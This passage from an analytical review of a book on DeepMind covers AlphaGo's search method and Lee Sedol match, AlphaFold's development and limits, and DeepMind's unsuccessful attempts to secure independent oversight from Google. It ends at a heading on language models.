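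Suppose AlphaGo has tried move A nine times with an average result of 0.50, and the policy network gives that move a probability of 0.4. The bonus is 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04, for a score of 0.54. AlphaGo has tried move B once, with a result of 0.45, and the policy network gives it a probability of 0.2. Its bonus is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.10 and its score is 0.55, so the next pass explores B. If the value network rates the new position at 0.2 and the quick game ends in a win, which counts as 1, the evaluation is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.6. B's average rises to 0.525 and its score to about 0.59, so AlphaGo explores it again. A loss counts as −1 and would have cut B's score to about 0.09, sending the search back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

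Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained to imitate people worked better in AlphaGo's search than a copy that self-play had made stronger. They suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on patterns from human play to choose which moves to examine, and reinforcement learning helped mainly with judging positions.

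Unlike the Atari program, AlphaGo could also try out possible futures before acting. That is close to the imagination Hassabis had studied for his doctorate. But AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it did not have to learn how its world worked.

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start before. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

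### The match in Seoul

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players of his generation, held the ninth and highest professional rank, while Fan Hui held the second. AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won by four games to one. Mallaby says DeepMind brought in all the media it could find and put up a million-dollar prize because it wanted far more attention than Deep Blue had received. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI then went "from total nerd obscurity to being somewhat notorious".

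The most famous moment came at move 37 of the second game. Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones, put one where no human master would have played, and some onlookers wondered if he had made a mistake. Lee was smoking on a balcony, and Hassabis recalls that Lee's expression changed when he came back and saw the board. The stone proved decisive much later in the game, "almost as if AlphaGo put the piece there for 100 moves later", Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East.

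The search rule helps explain how a program that had learned from people could play such an unhuman move. The policy network presumably gave move 37 a low probability, so its bonus was small. But bonuses shrink as the search visits moves more often, and a move that keeps leading to good positions can overtake the conventional choices.

Lee won the fourth game. At move 78 he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied with a series of poor moves and eventually resigned. This probably happened because AlphaGo's search concentrates on probable moves and can miss a strong reply that people rarely play. Later versions were stronger. According to a timeline from the University of Alberta, AlphaGo played sixty anonymous games online in early 2017 and then beat the Chinese player Ke Jie 3–0.

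Hassabis calls move 37 creative but does not rank it with the best human creativity. He says an AI would have to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go to reach that level. The distinction is sensible because AlphaGo always had fixed rules and a clear definition of winning.

### From Go to proteins

The Wire highlights a scene from the book in which Hassabis barely paused to celebrate. By midnight, on a street in Seoul, he was saying that DeepMind could now solve protein folding. Fortune (2020) had already reported that he said something similar to Silver after the match, so the story is older than the book, though both versions may come from Hassabis.

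Saplakoglu (2024), in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, adds that in Seoul Hassabis thought back to Foldit, an online game in which people with no training in biology folded proteins by eye. He reasoned that if AlphaGo could imitate the intuition of Go masters, a program might be able to imitate that of Foldit players. Saplakoglu says Hassabis had played Foldit as an undergraduate, which cannot be right, because the game came out in 2008 and he left Cambridge in 1997.

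Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. A cell builds each protein as a chain from twenty kinds of amino acids, and the chain folds into a particular shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does and which other molecules stick to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment usually means growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. Fortune cites an estimate of about twelve months and $120,000 per protein.

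In the 1950s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins in chemical solutions and found that they could refold themselves. A protein's amino acid sequence therefore seemed to contain the information needed to predict its shape. But an average protein has about 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, by the figure Hassabis uses, and a real one can fold in a thousandth of a second, so it cannot be trying them all. Scientists have since split the protein folding problem into predicting the final shape, finding the code that links sequence to shape, and explaining the physical process of folding. AlphaFold addresses only the first of these.

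Mallaby told the council that AlphaFold applied the idea behind AlphaGo to an even bigger space of possibilities. Hassabis draws the same parallel. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say this approach suits problems with a vast number of combinations, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator to produce more. The parallel explains well why DeepMind chose proteins, but it is rather misleading about how AlphaFold works. A Go program can play itself indefinitely, and the rules determine who won. DeepMind had a fixed stock of about 140,000 protein structures, collected by other scientists over decades in the public Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold learns from these examples without reinforcement learning or tree search, so it most resembles the AlphaGo network that imitated human moves.

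### The first AlphaFold and CASP13

Protein researchers already had a clear test of success in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Since the early 1990s, CASP has given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently found but not published. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the experimental results. A common score is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considered the problem effectively solved at a score above 90.

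DeepMind started working on proteins in 2016, with help from David Jones, a professor at University College London. The team used an idea from evolutionary biology. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore reveal which parts of the chain lie close together.

Other groups used these patterns to predict which amino acids touched. AlphaFold predicted the distances between them, which contain much more information. *How DeepMind Achieved Its Protein Folding Triumph*, a reader's essay on the book, compares this to the change from black-and-white to colour television. A conventional program then built a shape to fit the distances.

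AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score on proteins with no known relative to use as a template as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. Saplakoglu describes AlphaFold as about 2.5 times better than its nearest rival, but these totals give a ratio of about 1.4, so that figure must be based on another measure. The win surprised academic researchers who had worked on the problem for decades. But AlphaFold's lead on the hardest proteins was only about six points out of 100, and its predictions were still too rough for most biologists to use.

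### The leader who said it was impossible

In Mallaby's account, the head of the protein team then told Hassabis that they were the best in the world and should declare victory and move on. Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough to help people design medicines, but the team leader said this was impossible.

Hassabis had faced a similar situation at Elixir, where he demanded more than his engineers could deliver and the company failed. This time, Mallaby says, he sat in on the scientists' meetings to judge the "fluidity" of their debate about what to try next. If ideas came easily, he reasoned, there were still plenty of routes to explore, but it was time to stop once the talk dried up. He judged the fluidity to be high, so he continued the project under a new leader, who "cracked it". The old leader left, and Mallaby did not name him when he told the story at the council.

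The new leader was John Jumper, who had studied physics and simulated proteins on supercomputers at D. E. Shaw Research. He joined DeepMind in October 2017 after a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. He already believed that the Protein Data Bank held enough data to solve the problem and only the ideas were missing.

Jumper's recollections support the outline of Mallaby's account but not its order of events. He told Saplakoglu that Hassabis gathered the team and asked, "Are we going to go after solving this or not?" If not, Hassabis said, they should find other problems where they could have a really big impact. Saplakoglu places this meeting a few months before the CASP13 conference of December 2018, whereas Mallaby puts the argument after the victory. According to a biographical note from the lecture organisers TNQ, Jumper also became research lead in 2018, with the goal of redesigning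 the system. Mallaby probably compressed several months of discussion into one argument, or the team may have learned its results early.

In the recollections that Saplakoglu quotes, nobody mentions a leader who refused to go on or a test of fluidity. Both could still be true, since Jumper had little reason to tell a journalist about a colleague's removal, and Hassabis may never have told the team how he was judging their meetings. But the evidence for the test seems to be what Hassabis told Mallaby after it had worked.

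The departing leader may also have been partly right, since anyone who said the existing method could never reach the goal would have been correct. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the team tried to build on the first AlphaFold but eventually stopped making progress, so Jumper's group designed a different system.

Listening for fluidity has one advantage as a way of making decisions. Elixir's engineers had told Hassabis what he wanted to hear, but it is harder for scientists to fake a good argument with one another. Fluidity is still weak evidence, because people can have plenty of ideas about a problem they will never solve. Replacing the one person who said no could also discourage everyone else from disagreeing.

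### How AlphaFold 2 works

The new system, AlphaFold 2, directly predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps.

AlphaFold first searches large databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. It lines these up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It can also use the structures of similar proteins if it finds any.

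AlphaFold also builds a second table, where each entry holds working information about how two of the protein's amino acids relate in space. A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables together. Signs of shared mutation in the sequences change the pair entries, which in turn influence which parts of the sequences the network weighs most heavily.

The distances between amino acids also have to be consistent with one another. If amino acids A and B are 5 units apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart, because no triangle has a side longer than the other two combined. The Evoformer therefore updates its information about each pair using the other two sides of triangles that include that pair. This design makes it easier for the network to learn relationships that could exist in three dimensions, without anyone programming in the answer.

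A "structure module" then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. It moves and rotates the pieces step by step, at first without keeping them joined in a chain, so it can adjust every part at once. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the whole network several times. The right shape appears in the first few blocks for some proteins, but for one protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the predicted shape changed repeatedly and settled only near the end.

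AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100 for how accurate that part of the prediction is likely to be. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the predictions' actual accuracy for 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Biologists can use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to trust, though some scores will be misleading.

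The researchers first trained AlphaFold on known structures. They then had this early version predict about 350,000 more, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the known structures. Training took about eleven days.

The Evoformer relies heavily on attention, the transformer's central mechanism. DeepMind was getting excellent results from attention in biology while Hassabis still doubted language models.

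Progress was less smooth than Mallaby's "cracked it" suggests. Jumper told Saplakoglu that the first attempts were "terrible, but not as terrible as we expected". Later the team tested the system on proteins from about fifty papers in leading journals, to see whether it would have given biologists the same insights as the experiments. The predictions were close but lacked important details. Fixing this took six more months of small improvements.

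### CASP14 and the Nobel Prize

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the proteins, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors, gives the total scores.

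| | CASP13 (2018) | CASP14 (2020) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaFold's total score | 52.8 | 244.0 |
| Next group's total score | 36.6 | 92.1 |
| AlphaFold's lead on the hardest proteins, in points out of 100 | about 6 | 25 |

The totals can't be compared between years, because the contests used different proteins and the 2018 figures leave out those with a known relative. The widening lead on the hardest proteins is better evidence of progress. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Moult told the conference that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Jones, who had helped with the first version, remembers thinking that his favourite subject was dead.

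DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code in July 2021 and put its predicted protein structures in a free database. The database held about 350,000 structures that summer and about 200 million a year later, according to the reader's essay, which cites page numbers in Mallaby's book.

Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half for protein structure prediction. When Mallaby told the AlphaFold story at the council, he mentioned Jumper's share of the prize but not Baker's. Baker matters to that story too, because his program Rosetta had been the leading program at CASP since 1998 and his laboratory went on to design proteins that do not exist in nature.

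### How much of the problem AlphaFold solved

Mallaby told the council that in 2020 "all of the proteins in nature were unraveled". Brian Clegg liked the book, but he writes in his review that it would make a reader think AlphaFold had perfectly predicted every protein's structure, when its results are usually not accurate enough for direct practical use.

Clegg is right about "every". AlphaFold's 2020 achievement was a contest result on fewer than a hundred proteins and parts of proteins, and the 200 million predictions came later. Hassabis describes those as all the proteins known to science, but one database that Jumper and colleagues searched already held 2.2 billion sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater. Jumper describes the 200 million more carefully, as basically every protein from an organism whose genome scientists have sequenced.

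AlphaFold can also predict a protein's structure without predicting all of it reliably. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. Experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in them. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58 per cent, a figure that includes the 36 per cent with very high confidence. That is a large advance, but by AlphaFold's own confidence score, about two fifths of the amino acids still lack a reliable prediction. The reader's essay reports from the book that crystallography had not mapped 83 per cent of human *proteins*. That figure seems to confuse proteins with amino acids, though the mistake may be the essayist's.

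Many of the low-confidence stretches belong to disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape for even a better program to find. AlphaFold also does much worse when it can find fewer than about thirty related sequences, or when a protein gets its shape mainly from contact with different proteins around it.

Clegg, by contrast, understates AlphaFold's practical use. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data, AlphaFold's typical backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, about the width of an atom. Biologists have done a lot with predictions this accurate. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper describes a study of midnolin, a human protein that helps cells get rid of other proteins. Nobody knew how midnolin recognised them. The researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with almost all of about 500 proteins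 that seemed to depend on it. In about 40 per cent of cases, AlphaFold predicted that midnolin gripped the other protein like a clamp.

They then removed the gripped section from about ten of these proteins in the laboratory. Nine stopped breaking down, as predicted. The tenth only partly stopped, but AlphaFold had shown midnolin gripping it in two places, and removing both stopped the breakdown completely. The researchers used the prediction to choose their experiments, but they still had to do them. If Clegg means that biologists cannot rely on a prediction without checking it, many of them would agree.

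Estimates of AlphaFold's overall effect depend on what people count. Fortune (2025) cites a study that linked it "directly or indirectly" to some 200,000 research publications, which is a very loose test. Jumper told TIME that he was proudest of making all of structural biology "five or ten per cent faster". A gain of that size across a whole science would be remarkable for one program, though it sounds smaller than the effect Mallaby describes.

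AlphaFold 2's main scientific limit is that it predicts what Hassabis calls a static snapshot, while many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. In August 2026, after DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team and Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic, Moult said he still thought the project had met its goal. But in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he listed predicting a protein's changing shapes and how other molecules bind to it among the problems that "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

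Binding matters most for medicine. Mallaby told the council that once you know the shapes of all the proteins, you can invent drugs that attach to them. AlphaFold 2 could not represent typical drugs, which are small molecules, not proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, can predict where such molecules attach. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is building on that work. Jumper says an earlier step, choosing which protein to target, is the hardest part of developing a drug, because biologists do not understand most diseases well enough.

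## DeepMind's attempts to gain independent oversight from Google

While DeepMind's scientists worked on Go and proteins, its founders were trying to limit Google's control over the company. Mallaby tells this story in "Project Mario", the chapter Hassabis disliked. The business publication Colossus printed the chapter on the day the book came out, and its reporting has been the most discussed in the book. The press had already reported parts of the story in 2019, 2021 and 2025, mostly from anonymous sources, and those accounts differ from Mallaby's in places.

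### The safety terms of the sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, and he did not want it to decide alone what happened to AGI. The two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the journalist Hodson revealed in 2019 in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. Under the contract, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology of any AGI that DeepMind created. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, but the companies never published the members' names. Hassabis has also said that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

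Another source familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

The agreement had an obvious weakness, because it covered a technology that did not exist. Nobody would have called AlphaGo AGI, so Google could presumably use what DeepMind learned from it as it liked. If a later system could write software and pass exams but failed at simpler jobs, Google could deny that it was AGI while DeepMind insisted that it was. Unless the Ethics Board had the right to settle that argument, Google would decide, as the owner. The founders probably had doubts about the agreement too, since they spent years afterward asking for something stronger.

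### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn.

Hassabis then believed in what the book calls the singleton, the idea that AGI is safest if one leading team builds it without rivals. A team that is far ahead can stop for six months to test a dangerous system. If another team is only three months behind, stopping that long would lose the lead, possibly to people who will not test at all. Musk and Hoffman were rich enough to pay for a second team, so it made sense to give them a say in DeepMind.

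The effort failed, and in December 2015 Musk, Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. In a passage from the book that AI Book Review quotes, Mallaby compares this to the Fall in the Garden of Eden, with OpenAI as the serpent's work. He adds that Hassabis was also angry for the simpler reason that Musk and Hoffman had come as trusted guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

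Altman emailed Musk about a rival to Google in May 2015. If the SpaceX meeting came after that, Musk was advising DeepMind on safety while he considered competing with it, and Hassabis had good reason to feel deceived. But in that case the idea for OpenAI did not come from the meeting. OpenAI could also have learned of DeepMind's plans more directly, from several of its own early researchers who had worked at DeepMind. Former DeepMind employees have said these researchers copied some of DeepMind's plans, which OpenAI disputes.

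Other labs already threatened the singleton by then. Facebook had its own AI lab, and Google had a second one, Google Brain, which did not answer to Hassabis. OpenAI was a bigger threat because its founders also said they were aiming for AGI, and because they founded it specifically to keep Google from getting there alone.

Hassabis later had a chance to revive something like a singleton. Around 2019, according to people who knew about the conversation, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner in Silicon Valley that whichever laboratory came close to AGI should tell the other, and the two should then work together, so that neither would neglect safety in order to win. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He may not have trusted OpenAI to keep such a promise after 2015, but his refusal also suggests that he cared about which team would be in charge, as well as how many teams there were.

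### What Musk and Altman said at the time

Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In the May 2015 message, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Like Hassabis, he talked of a Manhattan Project, but with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

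Musk's first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In a February 2016 email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he told Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

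Hassabis wanted a single team, or "singleton", to build AGI because he thought rivalry would make it dangerous, while Musk wanted a second team because he thought the danger lay in one team having so much power. A single team that answered to people outside the company might have addressed both fears, and Hassabis soon tried to negotiate something close to that with Google.

Musk has also given more personal reasons. Testifying in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Larry Page, according to Fortune (2026). Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, for worrying about AI replacing people. In earlier testimony, Musk said Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Sutskever from Google. His emails are better evidence of why he acted in 2015, because he wrote them years before he was trying to win a lawsuit. Altman's emails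 are slightly less reliable evidence of his own motives, since he was asking Musk for help and knew what Musk feared.

OpenAI's founders soon had the same worry about one of their own. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that they all wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so it would be a mistake to set up OpenAI in a way that let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk replied that he'd had enough. He later suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

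Alarm about Hassabis continued into 2018. In February, Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked for Musk, told Musk that there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis in a meaningful way. That December he told Altman and Brockman that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to DeepMind. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he wrote. Yet Hassabis had by then spent several years trying to get some control of DeepMind away from Google.

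According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. The trial therefore did not settle who was right about OpenAI's purpose.

### Project Mario begins

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet. Google remained by far the largest part, but some of its more speculative ventures could now become separate companies with their own chief executives. In Mallaby's account, a proposal Google made during this reorganisation led to Project Mario.

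In 2025, people familiar with these talks gave reporters an account less favorable to Google. They said Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company within Alphabet, but executives including Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, opposed it, arguing that AI was too important to Google's strategy. The executives also pointed out that the self-driving car unit, now called Waymo, could expect many outside customers once it was separate, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

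Both accounts may be right. One Google executive may have offered DeepMind more freedom while another worked out the cost and objected. If so, Hassabis had some reason to think independence was available, and Porat's side had reason to think Google had never agreed to it.

### A board with nine votes

One early plan was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A simple majority would take five votes, so either DeepMind or Alphabet would need the support of two independents to win.

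| Independents who side with DeepMind | Votes for DeepMind | Votes for Alphabet | Winner |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | Alphabet |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Alphabet |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | DeepMind |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | DeepMind |

The board could not tie if every member voted. With only three members each from DeepMind and Alphabet, it could have deadlocked over every serious disagreement. The three independents would decide the outcome whenever the two companies voted as opposing blocks, though they had too few votes to pass a decision alone.

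Much would therefore depend on who picked the independents. If Alphabet could appoint two reliable allies as independents, it would have its five votes. Even a mild preference would matter. If each independent had a 60 per cent chance of siding with DeepMind and decided without regard to the others, the chance that all three would do so is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The chance that exactly two would is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 43 per cent. DeepMind would therefore win about 65 per cent of the votes. If each independent's chance of siding with DeepMind were only 40 per cent, it would win about 35 per cent.

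DeepMind's block was also less secure than Alphabet's, because its three members would work for a company that Alphabet owned and funded. If one of them voted with Alphabet, DeepMind would need all three independents to win, and Alphabet only one. The plan was still a large concession by Alphabet, which could not be outvoted under ordinary ownership.

Independent oversight would also have needed protection from Alphabet's power as a shareholder. DeepMind was a British company wholly owned by Alphabet, and under British law a majority of shareholders can normally dismiss a director. Unless the lawyers found a way around this, Alphabet could lose a vote and then replace the directors who had outvoted it.

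### Later plans and Hoffman's billion

This problem may help explain why DeepMind's leaders later sought to change the company's ownership or legal form. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. In a partial spin-out, other investors would hold some of the shares. A nonprofit structure would go further, because a nonprofit need not have shareholders who can claim its profits or sell it. According to the Journal's sources, the founders reasoned that no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

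Some of DeepMind's staff thought the matter was nearly settled. At a 2017 retreat in Scotland, Hassabis and other leaders told employees that they planned to break away from Google, according to people who knew about the event.

Citing Mallaby, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. Hassabis sought Hoffman's money even though he felt that Hoffman was one of two men who had double-crossed him over OpenAI.

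Hoffman's billion dollars would have covered DeepMind's losses for only a little over two years. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without that income, it would have needed £336 million, or roughly $435 million at the exchange rate of the time. This excludes any payment to Alphabet for its shares, and DeepMind was surely worth more after AlphaGo than the roughly $650 million Google had paid. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise far more from other people, or persuade Google to keep funding a company it no longer controlled.

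The pledge was probably more useful in the negotiations. Hassabis did not own DeepMind and so could not sell it, but he and his researchers could leave. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and a billion dollars made a new company more believable. But the founders also had a financial reason to stay. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with everything they were due from the sale.

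### The secret trading project

DeepMind also tried to build an AI that could make money in financial markets. The headline of TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, describes this as a hedge fund that Hassabis secretly built inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons. Simons was a mathematician whose firm, Renaissance Technologies, made some of the highest returns in investing history by finding patterns in prices.

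The project had begun as a possible partnership. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, visited DeepMind in London. According to a person who knew about the meeting, Hassabis called DeepMind "an Apollo programme", after which talking about markets felt "grubby". The two companies still agreed to continue and discussed a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later decided to do the research alone, with more than twenty researchers and engineers.

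Profits from trading could have strengthened the case for independence. Google's executives said that DeepMind had no customer except Google, and a trading program can make money without customers. But as long as Alphabet owned DeepMind, it would also have owned the profits, so a successful fund might have made Google even less willing to give up control.

According to one former employee, the system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but this doesn't show that it would have made money in real trading. AlphaGo could play millions of new games under fixed rules, while a trading program has only one history of prices to learn from. If researchers test a thousand strategies on the same ten years of prices, some will do very well by luck and then lose money in the eleventh year. Real trades also move prices, so a strategy that works in simulation can fail when used with a large sum.

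DeepMind eventually closed the project. The former employees who spoke to reporters in 2025 said that markets had proved difficult and that Hassabis was more interested in other things. They did not blame Google, and some had been surprised that Hassabis did not make trading a priority. This is hard to reconcile with his determination to beat Simons, unless he lost enthusiasm as the results disappointed him. Google would not discuss the project, saying only that its teams "constantly evaluate and prioritise".

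### DeepMind Health and patients' records

During the same years, Suleyman tried a different kind of oversight. He ran DeepMind's applied work, and in February 2016 he launched DeepMind Health at the Royal Society of Medicine, according to MDWiki's *Mustafa Suleyman*. DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient was getting worse. By the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

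Streams needed patients' records. The Royal Free, a London hospital group, gave DeepMind data on about 1.6 million people, most of whom did not know that a Google company was involved. In 2017 Britain's information commissioner found that the Royal Free, which was legally responsible for the records, had broken data protection law. The commissioner did not rule against DeepMind, but the company admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the NHS and its rules on patient data were.

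Suleyman had set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology to watch over this work. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the events told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside board member who shares legal responsibility for the company's decisions. Suleyman had scoffed at the request. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this.

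The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, took the opposite view. He told Hodson that its members provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected because they had no duty of confidentiality and could speak freely in public. A non-executive director can vote against a plan but usually has to keep quiet about it.

On 8 November 2018 Google announced a new health division, and five days later it said DeepMind Health would join the division. Hodson describes documents, released under freedom of information law, showing that the hospitals had three days' notice. The panel's members could criticise the decision but had no vote on it.

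In 2016 Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. These terms protected the data, but less broadly than Suleyman had promised, because the data became associated with a Google service once Streams became one. According to people close to the health team, many of its staff were angry and more of them planned to leave.

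### Suleyman leaves DeepMind

On 21 August 2019, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had placed Suleyman on leave. DeepMind described the leave as time off after ten hectic years. In December, Suleyman announced that he was moving to Google, where he worked on AI policy.

A different explanation came out in January 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had complained of bullying and that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate. Suleyman apologised, saying that he had driven people too hard and that his management had not always been constructive. By 2023 he was running Inflection, an AI company he had founded with Hoffman and a former DeepMind researcher.

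Whatever the reason for Suleyman's departure, it probably weakened Project Mario. He and Hassabis had recruited Hoffman together, and he had focused on oversight since the sale. DeepMind also lost a supporter at the top of Alphabet in December 2019, when Page stepped down as chief executive. Page had wanted to build AI since before he founded Google, and Hodson considered him Hassabis's most important sympathiser there.

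### Google says no

Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to Singh, DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who could outvote the other members. On the proposed nine-member board, Alphabet would have needed the support of two outsiders to win a vote.

The two press accounts from that period are difficult to reconcile. In 2019 Hodson's source believed that DeepMind had firm legal control over any AGI it built. By 2021, DeepMind had apparently spent a long time asking for independence and ended up with a review board that Google dominated. The old agreement may have remained in force for AGI alone, with the new board reviewing everything else. Or Hodson's source, who had inside knowledge of the deal, may have trusted it too much.

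Google has said little about the refusal. When reporters asked in 2025 about Hassabis's efforts to separate DeepMind from Google, a spokesperson said that DeepMind had always looked for the best structure for its goals and that "naturally that evolves over time". This omits the main point of Mallaby's chapter, that Google chose a different structure from the one DeepMind's leaders wanted. Hassabis's public remarks have been more positive than Mallaby's account. In a 2024 documentary about DeepMind, he praised the sale for letting the company "run independently, in London" and do pure research.

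Google probably resisted independent oversight because it had paid for DeepMind's losses for seven years and its executives thought AI was central to their business. A board that could overrule Alphabet might have blocked a product just as a competitor was releasing one. Shareholders would also have asked why the company was giving up control of something so expensive.

Google's reasons for negotiating for so long are less clear. It may have taken the idea of independent oversight seriously, at least while Page was in charge. But long negotiations also benefited Google, because it kept ownership of DeepMind while the prospect of independence gave researchers a reason to stay. Mallaby's sources on DeepMind's side could know how the talks felt to them, but they are less reliable on whether Google ever meant to agree.

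### From formal control to personal influence

Mallaby concludes that Hassabis gave up on formal governance and came to rely on his personal influence inside Google. He had tried a contract, a safety board and a new legal structure, and none had given outsiders real power over DeepMind. But if he was the person building Google's most advanced AI, its executives would have to listen to him. He gained much more influence in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of the combined group.

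OpenAI's history gives this view some support. Its founders got the sort of structure that DeepMind's had wanted, with a nonprofit board that did not answer to investors. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and he was back within days. A nine-member board at DeepMind might also have struggled to enforce an order for Hassabis or Google to stop.

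But Project Mario was originally meant to keep any single company from controlling AGI, and Hassabis's personal influence doesn't do that. He can argue for caution, but Google's chief executive can overrule him without a vote or any public explanation. Relying on his influence also makes oversight depend on his character rather than on institutions, which is what worried Musk and Sutskever in their emails. Axios quotes Mallaby on the "classic criticism" of Hassabis, that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. An independent board would have been useful in that situation.

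Influence of this kind also depends on keeping the job. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026. A seat on an independent board would not have passed to his successor with control of the laboratory.

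## Language models, ChatGPT and Gemini, 2017 to early 2026

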